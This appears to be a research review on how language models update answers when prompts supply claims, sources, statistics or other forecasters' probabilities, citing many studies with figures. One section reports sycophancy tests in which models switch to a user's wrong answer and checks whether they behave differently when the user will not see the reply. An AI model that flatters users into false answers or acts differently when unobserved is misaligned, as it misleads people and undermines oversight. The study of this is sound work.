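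In single-source updating, Claude followed a single bare assertion 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, and both did so almost as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. The text therefore doesn't have to be long or persuasive, as the passages in the 2023 experiment were. Name-swapped passages were probably weaker because leftover clues made them less coherent. However, Jeripity Venkata never varied the quality of the sentence, so only the older studies support the claim that quality decides these cases.

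The test of competitive integration was a two-turn conversation in which the model's earlier answer appeared as its own message and the user's next message contained the false sentence. This time, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama followed the false sentence less often when the subject was more famous. Claude followed it for 95.3% of the questions about subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.7% of those about subjects with the most. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's rate hardly changed, at 96.0% and 94.5%.

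Gemma 3 had also switched less often on the city-latitude questions when it saw its first answer, even though recalling an answer adds no evidence about the fact. The wording may explain part of the new result, because the second message in the two-turn version also announced that a new source disagreed, and the single-source prompt had no such warning. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time in the two-turn version, compared with 98.2% when the user's message reported the model's earlier answer without that announcement. The drop could come from seeing the answer in the model's own message, from the announcement or from both.

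Page views are also an imperfect measure of certainty. Without help, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and for obscure films the "knowledge" that the sentence contradicted was often a wrong guess. Some of the false sentences were absurd. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama's greater resistance to the bare sentences came partly from cases like this, which again shows that the plausibility of the supplied value matters.

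Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to rely only on the document, all five models followed the false sentence nearly every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, but Llama still followed it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%.

GPT-5.5 could evidently still produce its original answer with the false sentence in the prompt. Many of the overrides behind its near-100% rate in the single-source test may therefore have come from treating the question as a request for the document's answer, not from a loss of confidence in its own. Jeripity Venkata measured no probabilities, and final answers alone can't distinguish these explanations. The document influenced Llama and DeepSeek, however, more than the instruction allowed.

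### When memory defeats the text

The opposite failure occurs when the text is clear enough to settle the question, but the model answers from memory anyway. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, gave models short stories in which one event leads to another. In one story, a woman's stressful job causes her to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and the cheerfulness sharpens her thinking. The model has to judge whether the stressful job leads to greater happiness in this story, which it does, although stressful jobs don't generally make people happier.

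Their main tests used GPT-4o. For the results below, they took chains of causes from a database of causal claims from the web. They either had a model write a story around each chain or assembled a story from real sentences.

| Stories | Agree with common knowledge | Conflict with it | Conflict, with step-by-step reasoning | Conflict, answer read from a causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 99.8% | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
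| Assembled from real sentences | 90.9% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model listed all the causal links in the story, and the researchers read the answer from its list without asking it again. The high scores mean that the model had usually understood the story. It failed when asked a direct question that common knowledge also seemed to answer.

Some of those failures are defensible. The scoring assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. One chain ran from streambank erosion to higher prices, and a careful reader might accept every link yet doubt that the erosion raises prices. The assumption is easy to miss when the conclusion is familiar. The 52.1% probably overstates how often the model disregarded the text, but the gap between 67.2% and 98.7% on the simpler stories is harder to dismiss.

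GPT-4's refusal to accept that blood sugar affects age looks similar, but it was correct because that question was about the real world rather than a story, where facts can be made up.

In *MWE-ECL*, He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in current models. Their prompts begin with a clue, such as a description of a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, followed by up to about 128,000 tokens of neutral text and then the sentence "Riley spilled the beans." The model must choose between the literal meaning and the usual one, that Riley revealed a secret. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model what the opening scene was and how it interpreted the sentence when given no clue.

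Without the clue, DeepSeek V4 Pro misread 175 items. It identified the opening scene in 98.9% of those items when asked, but the clue corrected its reading in only 80.6%. When one prompt contained both questions, the model identified every scene but still misread 8% to 10% of the sentences, so using separate prompts doesn't fully explain the gap. Its overall accuracy was 88.0% with the longest filler, close to its 89.1% average, so length wasn't the main cause either.

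The failure is far from universal. Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 corrected every wrong reading, and the other four models corrected between 87% and 94%. The test also favours quick answers, because models had to reply with one letter and five of the eight ran with extended reasoning switched off. He and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would close the gap.

In ClashEval the document contained the answer, so a model could copy it. The stories and the warehouse only imply the answer, so the model has to work it out while a familiar alternative is available. That may be why models tend to follow the text in ClashEval but can fall back on memory in the other cases. The studies differ in many other ways, though. A proper test would use the same facts and vary only whether the text states the conclusion or implies it.

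### What holds across models and domains

The best-supported condition is the model's prior odds between its own answer and the supplied one. Models switch more readily when they were less sure of their own answer and when they already found the supplied one plausible. This pattern appears when prior odds are estimated from token probabilities, in ClashEval and arithmetic, and from page views, in the experiments on GPT-4 and on four of the five newer models. Gemini is a partial exception because it followed the false sentence so often that its responses varied too little to show much of a pattern.

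The evidence on coherence is more limited. The only direct comparison of swapped names with rewritten passages used models from 2023, and ClashEval shows that a changed value in an otherwise genuine document often overrides what the model already knows. The effect of recalling an answer depends on the model and perhaps on the wording.

A model's size is not enough to predict how far it defers to supplied information. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memorized information. But on word problems, Llama-3.1-70B adopted the supplied answer 34,564 times, while Llama-3.3-70B, a model of the same size, did so only 25,322 times. Kawada and Kellis found that the combination of model and domain accounted for 49% to 80% of the variation in each of the influences they measured. Llama-3.3-70B's prior weight was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles, so a test in one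 domain does not reliably predict the same model's behaviour in another.

Being able to spot an error doesn't guarantee that a model will reject it either. In the logic puzzles, a solution has to satisfy a list of conditions that are easy to check one by one. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to check them, but adopted every one when they were given as suggested answers to the puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the reverse mistake with the warehouse, where it didn't use the clue even though it could report it.

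## How do wording, source and other text in the prompt change the shift?

When instructed to trust its own knowledge over the document, GPT-5.5 rejected most of the false sentences it otherwise accepted. Smaller changes to a prompt can also affect how much a model's confidence shifts. Some should, because a claim from a textbook is better evidence than the same claim from a stranger. Others, such as a different answer format, have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

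### "You learned" or "someone said"

Jhang changed only the words that introduced the evidence, a new sentence supporting or opposing a statement about a scene. Those words were either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang measured how far, on average, a model's verbalised probability moved in the direction the sentence's writer intended.

With the first wording, all 15 configurations (a configuration is a model with particular settings) moved in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The wording "Someone said that" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them, or by between a tenth and just over a third. The two wordings had about the same effect on the other two, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B. Extra reasoning made no difference to the reduction for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was 4.1 points at both low and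 high reasoning effort.

Hearsay should move a model less. If a report matters only because it makes the new sentence more likely to be true, the laws of probability give the size of the reduction:

$$\frac{\text{shift after a report}}{\text{shift after a fact}} = \frac{c-u}{1-u}$$

Here $u$ is the probability of the new sentence before anyone says it, and $c$ is its probability afterward. If the probability rises from 20% to 80%, the ratio is 0.75, and a 20-point shift shrinks to 15 points.

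A claim should also lose more of its effect as hearsay if it was less believable to begin with. Suppose people are 20 times more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false. A claim that started at 30% then rises to 90% and keeps 85% of the effect it would have if it were known to be true. One that started at 5% rises only to 51% and keeps 49%.

That may explain why presenting sentences as reports instead of facts weakened opposing sentences more than supporting ones in gpt-6.1-sol. Supporting sentences raised its probability by 25.9 points as facts and 23.3 as reports, while opposing sentences lowered it by 24.7 and 16.5. The opposing sentences may well have been less plausible, because their writers had to find a twist in an ordinary scene. But Jhang didn't measure plausibility, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed the reverse pattern, with the effect of supporting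 sentences falling from 14.4 points to 4.7 and the effect of opposing ones staying at about 25.6.

The formula also implies that reporting a fact should never move the probability in the opposite direction from stating it directly, as long as hearing the report makes the fact more likely to be true. Yet in all seven configurations that Jhang compared in detail, movements in the wrong direction were more common with "Someone said that". The rate rose from 7.9% to 12.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of movement, and suggests that "someone said" can imply that the speaker doubts the claim.

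Noise could produce the same result. If a report halves every shift and the random variation stays the same, more of the small shifts will come out in the wrong direction. Even with the first wording, 45% to 77% of the wrong-way shifts, depending on the configuration, were 10 points or less. When Jhang asked the same question twice, Qwen3-8B's answers differed by 9.6 points on average and gpt-6.1-sol's by 2.3.

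That explanation is less convincing for a few extreme cases. One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the opposing sentence is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B's probability for the statement fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this as something "learned", but rose to 100% when the prompt presented it as something "someone said". Dismissing the remark would be sensible, but should leave the probability at 80%.

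The comparison covers only two phrases, and one of them, "something else you learned", implies that the sentence is true. Part of the difference may come from that implication rather than from doubt about an unnamed speaker. The result also may not hold in other languages. Jhang, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) ran a test in Turkish using verb suffixes that mark how a speaker got the information. People responded consistently to the source's credibility, whereas the models' response was unstable and often reversed.

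### One probability or five

Changing the question can have a larger effect than changing the evidence. Jhang asked for either a single probability or five estimates with weights, and took the weighted average of the five. The table shows the share of answers at 5% or below or at 95% or above, and the average movement in the intended direction.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
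|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

Asking for five estimates leaves more room to measure a shift, but it also reduced the shift, by a lot in the two small models and slightly in the larger ones. Averaging explains some of the reduction, because it mixes the model's main answer with less likely ones. With Gemma 4 31B, the weighted average moved 2.9 points less than a single estimate, the unweighted average moved 7.0 points less, and the estimate with the highest weight moved slightly more. But in OLMo-2, even the highest-weighted estimate moved by only 5.5 points, so something besides averaging also reduced the shift.

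The five-estimate prompt also made the small models' answers less steady. With a single estimate, Qwen3-8B's probability did not change after 23% of the supporting sentences. With five estimates, that share fell to 5%, but the share of movements in the wrong direction rose from 14% to 34%.

The format of the answer can also affect the shift. In a smaller test on 30 items, GPT-4o mini moved by an average of 21.6 points when it gave one estimate and 13.2 when it gave five. When it had to write the five as bare JSON, a data format for software, it moved by only 6.7. GPT-4.1 mini moved by 20.5, 12.0 and 11.9 points in the same three conditions, so JSON doesn't reduce the shift in every model. Both are older, small models. Still, the way of asking reduced OLMo-2's shift by almost 14 points, more than "Someone said that" reduced it for any of the 15 configurations.

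### Who makes the claim

"Someone" is about the weakest source a prompt can name. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested stronger ones in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to it. They used the wrong answer that was most plausible according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B. The source was the user ("I believe the answer is…"), a friend, a professor, a standard textbook, several experts who agreed independently, or a lookup tool that the model called.

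All of these sources could change the models' answers, but a credible outside source did so far more often than the user, and the user did so more often than an unnamed third party. The lookup tool was especially influential, though most models switched nearly as often when the user reported what the tool had returned. The mention of a lookup result therefore mattered more than whether it came from the tool or the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers in one prompt, the models that switched chose the source's answer more often. This fits the arithmetic experiments on open models, where the prior weight was lower for a tool's output than for a user's claim.

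The models differed greatly in how easily they switched. In a related test, the model had previously answered half of the questions wrongly, and the added sentence gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore usually did not adopt the suggestion, even when the source was described as trustworthy.

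Other prompts stated how often the source was correct. The models adopted its answer more often as this figure rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. They should trust a more accurate source more, but the right size of the shift depends on what kinds of mistakes the source makes. The table gives the likelihood ratio for the source's answer against one rival on a question with ten options.

| Stated accuracy | Errors spread evenly over the wrong options | Errors all on the most tempting wrong option |
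|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 81 | 9 |

A source that is right only 20% of the time is still more accurate than random guessing among ten options, so its endorsement can be weak evidence for an answer. But if all its mistakes fall on the most tempting wrong option, its endorsement of that option is evidence against it. Shapira and colleagues used tempting wrong options, so the correct value probably lies between those in the two columns. A model that sometimes follows the 20% source therefore isn't clearly making a mistake.

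The ratio between the 90% and 20% rows is 36 in both columns, so the model's log-odds should be 3.6 higher with the 90% source than with the 20% source, whatever kind of mistakes the source makes. Measuring this difference would be a clean test of whether a model gives a stated accuracy the right weight, but the experiment on the four recent models recorded only which option they chose.

Shapira and colleagues measured probabilities in two small models from 2024. In Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.6 when it came from a user and by 6.5 when it came from a reliable source. On a four-option question, 5.6 is the correct shift for a person who is right about 99% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over the other options. The source made a difference in Llama, but a small one compared with the effect of any suggestion. In Qwen2.5-7B,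 the shifts were 16.4 and 25.0, both larger than any human source could justify.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

Real prompts rarely state a source's accuracy. More often they name a website, and the model has to judge how far to trust it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues found in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) that models were very bad at this. They asked 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named news site had reported a figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, two or three times the true answer. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, with reliability measured by a composite of published ratings.

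When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the models changed their estimate more for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The size of the change correlated only weakly with the site's popularity (0.07) and even less with its reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were no better at favoring reliable sites, but they were better at resisting false figures. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

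The scores of 51% to 52% probably make the models look worse than they are, because a tie counts as half a success. A pair of trials is a tie if the model ignores both sites or copies the figure from both. The models left their estimate unchanged in 48% of all trials. If 90% of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the model favoured the better site in 70% of the others. The ratings may also be a poor guide to these questions, because a site with unreliable political coverage can still correctly report how many legs a spider has.

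The models may also have discounted the user's report of what the site said, rather than the site itself, since the prompt gave no other evidence that the quotation was real. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. They told the models that a web search had verified the quotation, or presented the claim as a retrieved snippet, and the results were similar.

Credible sources had much more influence in the experiments with GPT-5.6 and Claude 5, but those prompts described the source's reliability, for example by calling it a standard textbook or saying it was 90% accurate. When a prompt gives only the name of a news site, the model has to recall the site's reputation and apply it without a reminder.

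In another prompt, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate the site's reliability before answering again, which separates judging reliability from using it. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had a fair amount of information about the sites. The size of the change in their estimates then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, and its correlation with the published ratings rose to 0.09. Models therefore seem to use a reliability rating more easily when it is already written down, even if they wrote it themselves. But some of the 0.46 correlation probably comes from following instructions, because Ashkinaze and colleagues also told the models in that prompt to change their estimates more for more reliable sources.

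The studies also differ in other ways. Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models, stated a wide range of source accuracies, and had the models pick an option instead of giving a number. A good next experiment would be to give one recent model the same news sites and questions, with and without a sentence stating how often each site is right.

### Users, documents and persuasive phrasing

A prompt often contains both a user's opinion and a retrieved document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attributed the same kinds of claims to either a user or a document. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on everyday knowledge and school mathematics. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set.

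The preference for documents was usually mild, with the user's influence averaging about 0.9 times the document's. The models kept their correct answer about 41% of the time when a wrong claim came from the user and 31% when it came from a document. The preference seems to come partly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the Llama models were influenced more by the user, with an average ratio of 1.19, and afterwards the ratio was 0.85.

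Richer wording nearly erased the difference between the influence of users and documents. Li and colleagues compared bare templates that stated an answer with claims that GPT-4o had written to suit each question's context. With the richer claims, the ratio of user to document influence rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on everyday knowledge and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics. The model's own knowledge also had less effect. On everyday knowledge, having known the answer beforehand multiplied the odds of a correct response by 26 with the bare claims and by 14 with the richer ones. The added detail made the claims sound better informed but did not make them more likely to be true.

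Li and colleagues also measured changes in token probabilities in bits, where one bit is a doubling or halving of the probability of the correct answer. Correct claims raised that probability by about 2 bits on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 7.3 bits on everyday knowledge, which would take a model from 80% to about 0.5%. A model that starts at 80% can gain only 0.3 bits before it reaches 100% but can lose far more, so the larger drop doesn't show that models give false claims more weight. When the user and the document disagreed about the answer, their effects largely cancelled out, which is reasonable if the two are about equally credible.

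The way a user expresses a belief also affects how persuasive it is. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, distinguished 17 types of expression by form, tone, degree of certainty and the speaker's apparent grounds for the belief. Some were consistently more persuasive than others in tests on 16 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to accept the user's belief less often, so a phrase that sways a small model may have less effect on a larger one.

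### Repetition and order

Independent agreement among several experts is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but repeating a single source adds no evidence. Models don't always respect this difference. Jhang, Schuster and colleagues (2026) gave models two conflicting documents with labelled sources and found that the models preferred institutions to individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source several times reversed this preference.

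A reader who counted each repetition as a new independent source would make the same error. On a question with two possible answers, a source that is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9. Six independent sources of the weaker kind have a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11, which is more than the stronger source's 9, but a single weak source that repeats itself six times still has a ratio of 1.5.

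The arithmetic experiments seemed to show the opposite, because a second message identical to the first had little further effect. But those experiments tested only one repetition and included no competing document.

In the same experiments, the later of two messages had more influence. Shapira et al. and Li et al. each used both orders, so their comparisons of sources are fair. But in software that always puts the retrieved documents before the user's question, the result could be more lopsided than the published averages.

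### Instructions and other text without evidence

Instructions about how to use a document can change how much a model relies on it, even though they aren't evidence about the claim. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a strict prompt that ordered it to adhere to the retrieved text and a loose prompt that invited it to use its own judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4o took the document's answer less often, and this rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. So the standard prompt partly explains why the study found a weak relationship between a model's confidence and how often the document overrode its answer.

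Li and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. When given a wrong claim, the model kept its correct answer 45% of the time under a neutral instruction, 57% when told to rely on its own knowledge, and 33% when told to rely on the user.

Neutral text, which neither supports a claim nor tells the model what to do with it, seems to matter less, at least in the cases researchers have tested. It made almost no difference in the experiments with Gemma's adviser and with "Riley spilled the beans."

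Shapira and colleagues tested whether a user's false belief shifts a model's answers less when the model is told that the user won't see them. In half of the prompts, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might reply. In the other half, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. If models adopt a user's false belief to please the user, they should do so less often in the second condition. But the belief shifted their answers by about the same amount in both.

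The models had understood the difference. They answered questions about who would see the reply, and a side task offered points that depended on whether the user received it. But both versions of the prompt also included a rule that only factual correctness would count towards the model's score. This removed much of the reason to please the user even when the user would see the reply, so the test may have missed an effect that exists in ordinary conversations. A stricter version would leave out the scoring rule and change only who sees the reply.

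## Does added evidence make the answers more reliable?

Evidence can improve a model's answers in three ways, which are easy to confuse but can each happen without the others. It can move the model closer to the truth, shift the model's confidence by the amount the evidence justifies, or make its confidence match its accuracy more closely.

Suppose half of 200 drugs work, and trials come out positive for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. That gives 100 positive trials, 80 of them for drugs that work. A model that starts out 50% confident that each drug works and follows Bayes' rule moves to 80% after a positive trial. This takes it further from the truth on the 20 drugs that don't work, but the shift is still correct and the 80% is calibrated. Suppose a second model jumps to 99% instead. It is closer to the truth than the first model on the 80 drugs that work, and a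 test that only counts right answers gives both models the same score. But only 80% of the drugs it rates at 99% work. Its Brier score on all 100 drugs, where lower is better, is 0.196, compared with 0.160 for the first model and 0.250 for a model that stayed at 50%. The evidence therefore improved the second model's answers, but less than it could have.

### Causal judgements with and without statistics

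Takayama and colleagues compared GPT-4's causal judgements with accepted graphs for three public datasets, on cars (5 variables), weather (6) and proteins in cells (11). They took the statistics from three algorithms: DirectLiNGAM, the only one that produces causal coefficients; PC, which tests whether two variables are still related once others are held constant; and Exact Search, which scores whole graphs. The table gives the F1 scores of GPT-4's own judgements.

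| Dataset and algorithm | No statistics (0) | Links only (1) | Bootstrap (2) | Coefficients (3) | Both (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, PC | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | | |
| Cars, Exact Search | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 | | |
| Cars, DirectLiNGAM | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Weather, PC | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | | |
| Weather, Exact Search | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 | | |
| Weather, DirectLiNGAM | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
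| Proteins, PC | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.46 | | |
| Proteins, Exact Search | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | | |
| Proteins, DirectLiNGAM | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Takayama and colleagues conclude that the statistics improve GPT-4's judgements. But of the 24 scores with statistics, 13 are lower than the score without them, 8 are higher and 3 are the same. The average change is −0.01.

They base their conclusion on part of the table. They set the car data aside because its five variables may leave too little information for the statistics to make a difference, and they put most weight on Exact Search and DirectLiNGAM. On the weather and protein data, these two algorithms account for 7 higher scores and 5 lower ones. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, a result at least that favorable would occur 39% of the time. Their reason for discounting the car data is plausible, but they gave it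 after the results were in. The strongest evidence that the statistics help is probably in the last column, where the fullest prompt raised the score on two datasets and lowered it on one, but that is only three comparisons.

The table doesn't show that statistics do harm, either. Without statistics, the choice of algorithm doesn't change the prompt, so all 24 comparisons rely on three baseline scores, and a baseline that was high by chance would affect eight of them. Many of the differences in score are also tiny. On the car data, GPT-4 without statistics found four of the five accepted links and added five others, for a score of 0.57. One more wrong link would lower the score to 0.53, and a single differently worded assessment could easily add one.

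The two largest changes both came from the weather data with the list of links alone, where GPT-4's score rose to 0.67 with Exact Search and fell to 0.20 with DirectLiNGAM. The algorithms' own graphs scored 0.59 and 0.22, so GPT-4 did better with the more accurate evidence. The car data show the same pattern, since Exact Search had the best graph and was the only algorithm whose links raised GPT-4's score. The protein data don't, because PC had the best graph, at 0.44, but its links lowered GPT-4's score the most.

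The final graphs come from the algorithm's second run. When GPT-4 judged the links without statistics, its constraints improved the algorithm's graph in all nine combinations of dataset and algorithm, and the average F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.58. Adding statistics from the algorithms' output to the prompt made the final graph better in 1 case, left it equally good in 10 and made it worse in 13, so this evidence did not clearly help GPT-4.

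Takayama and colleagues accept that the prompt without statistics generally gives good final graphs. The exception they find is DirectLiNGAM, where either the links or the bootstrap probabilities lead to a better result. But this finding depends on choosing the better of those two prompts for each dataset after seeing the scores. Even then, the F1 score on the weather data falls from 0.67 to 0.60, although precision (the share of reported links that are correct) rises.

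Their clearest success is on the health-screening data. When the prompt included bootstrap probabilities, with or without coefficients, the second run dropped the impossible effect of HbA1c on age and restored the effect of age on HbA1c. But GPT-4 was confident enough that age affects HbA1c to force that link into the graph even when the prompt contained no statistics.

### Raw data instead of conclusions

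Susanti and Färber put 100 rows of raw data into the prompt of a January 2024 version of GPT-4. They used three small textbook networks, on lung disease, cancer and a transport survey, and two ways of asking. One went through the variables pair by pair. The other built the graph outwards, starting from variables that nothing else affects. The data raised the F1 score in all six combinations, by between 0.04 and 0.11. (The paper's introduction mentions a gain of 0.15, but the largest in its results is 0.11.)

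Correlations calculated from the data helped less reliably. They raised the score in four of the six cases, but with the pair-by-pair method they cut it from 0.45 to 0.20 on the transport survey. The average gain was 0.005, compared with 0.075 for the raw data. This is odd if GPT-4 was analysing the rows, because a correlation does part of that analysis. But a correlation is the same in both directions, so it may have led the model to report links that don't exist.

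Susanti and Färber averaged only four runs for each score. They also didn't include a control with scrambled data. Scrambled data might have raised the scores too, as reversed data did in one of Cai and colleagues' tests.

A larger test found no general benefit. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* reports results for 14 networks with 5 to 76 variables. Adding data raised GPT-4o's F1 score on 5 of them and lowered it on 9, with an average change of −0.02. Network size seems to matter, since the score rose on 3 of the 4 networks with up to 8 variables but on only 2 of the 10 larger ones. On the transport survey, where Susanti and Färber had found a gain, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.54. The older GPT-3.5 failed altogether on 11 of the 14 networks when the prompt included data.

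The same paper tested whether more precise data help. Six models from 2024 or earlier had to find correlations among three variables, using numbers rounded to between one and eight significant digits. They did slightly better with one or two digits than with more. With the most precise numbers, they scored close to 0.5, which the paper equates with guessing. The extra digits would not hurt a statistical program, but these models had to read the numbers as strings of tokens.

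The paper also argues that prompts can inflate results by giving away the answer. If the background text says that a gene causes a disease, a model that reports the link is only repeating what it read. That is fine for someone who wants a correct answer, but the higher score then measures reading comprehension. It can't show that the model would draw the right conclusion from evidence that doesn't state it.

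Takayama and colleagues' protein data have a milder version of this problem, because an earlier statistical analysis partly determined the accepted graph. An algorithm that makes the same errors as that analysis would look more accurate than it is, and so would a model that relied on the algorithm's output.

### When the document states the answer

ClashEval tests models with documents that are meant to state the answer. When Wu and colleagues supplied a correct document, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1%, Claude Opus's from 46.3% to 93.9% and Llama-3's from 22.8% to 80.5%. The gain was greatest on topics where the models were least accurate without the document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1% on news questions and from 57.8% to 86.3% on drug doses, so it still got about one dose in seven wrong when the document gave the correct figure.

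Adding more documents made the answers slightly less accurate. With four extra documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.2% and Claude Opus's was 84.3%. The correct document was still in the prompt, so the extra text must have caused the drop.

Search can have an equally large effect on scientific questions. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked models to assign the correct level of confidence to scientific statements. Online search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the paper concludes that the models had lacked evidence more than reasoning ability. Some of the gain may have come from looking up the answers, if the search found pages that give the confidence level.

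These figures show what correct evidence can do, but some of the evidence in real prompts is wrong. How often it has to be right depends on three accuracies, which Kawada and Kellis combine in a formula. Let $G$ be the model's accuracy without help, $P^+$ its accuracy when the source gives a correct answer and $P^-$ its accuracy when the source gives a wrong one. If the source is right with probability $r$, the model's accuracy with the source is $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$. This equals $G$ when

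$$r = \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}$$

A source that is right more often than this rate improves the model's accuracy, and one that is right less often reduces it, as long as correct answers from the source help more than wrong ones. The table shows an invented example with one source and two models.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the source is right | 90% | 97% |
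| Accuracy when the source is wrong | 20% | 45% |
| Break-even reliability of the source | 14% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a source that is right 80% of the time | 76% | 87% |

The source more than doubles the weak model's accuracy but lowers the strong model's by three points, from the 90% it would have kept by ignoring the source. A Bayesian who knows a source's reliability never loses accuracy on average by consulting it, so a loss like this means that the model gives its own answer too little weight or misestimates how reliable the source is.

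Kawada and Kellis found this reversal in their arithmetic experiments. They measured a model's ability separately for each problem, by having it try the problem 48 times without help. So when they say, as they usually do, that evidence helps weak models and harms strong ones, "weak" and "strong" also describe the same model on hard and easy problems. On problems that a model almost never solved, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems it usually solved, the same kind of wrong answer lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%, and on some that it always solved, from 100% to 40.8%.

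A wrong answer can help if it is close to the right one, because it indicates roughly where the right answer lies. In the measurements, supplying a value also made other answers near it more probable. In eight of the nine models, a near miss helped when the model's accuracy without help was below a certain point and did harm above it. That point lay between 16% and 47%, so a near miss began to do harm well before the model could solve a problem reliably.

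Evidence from a fairly good source helps more than it harms. Kawada and Kellis considered a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives near misses, on problems spread evenly over a range of difficulty. Compared with consulting the source only when that helps, accuracy was at most 9.5 percentage points lower when the source was always consulted and 18 to 35 points lower when it was never consulted. A user who has to choose one policy for all questions would therefore do better to supply such evidence.

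The formula gives a rough break-even point for ClashEval. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it kept its answer 32.7% of the time. If it almost never found the right answer when both its own answer and the document were wrong, its accuracy with a wrong document was about 0.467 × 0.327, or 15%. The break-even reliability is (46.7 − 15.3)/(94.1 − 15.3), or about 40%. For Claude Opus, which kept its correct answers more often, it is about 29%. Most reference works are far more reliable than that, so documents should usually make these models more accurate, even though both models often switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the document is wrong. Subtler errors than those in ClashEval would raise the break-even point, but for GPT-4o it couldn't exceed about 50%, the value if every wrong document led to a wrong answer.

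### Another forecaster's probability

Questions about the future are a harder test because no document can contain the answer. A prompt can offer at most someone else's probability. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 this kind of evidence on 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model first gave a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 55%, and the researchers took the midpoint as its forecast. They then told it the human participants' median forecast and let it revise its range. They repeated this three times per question.

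| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

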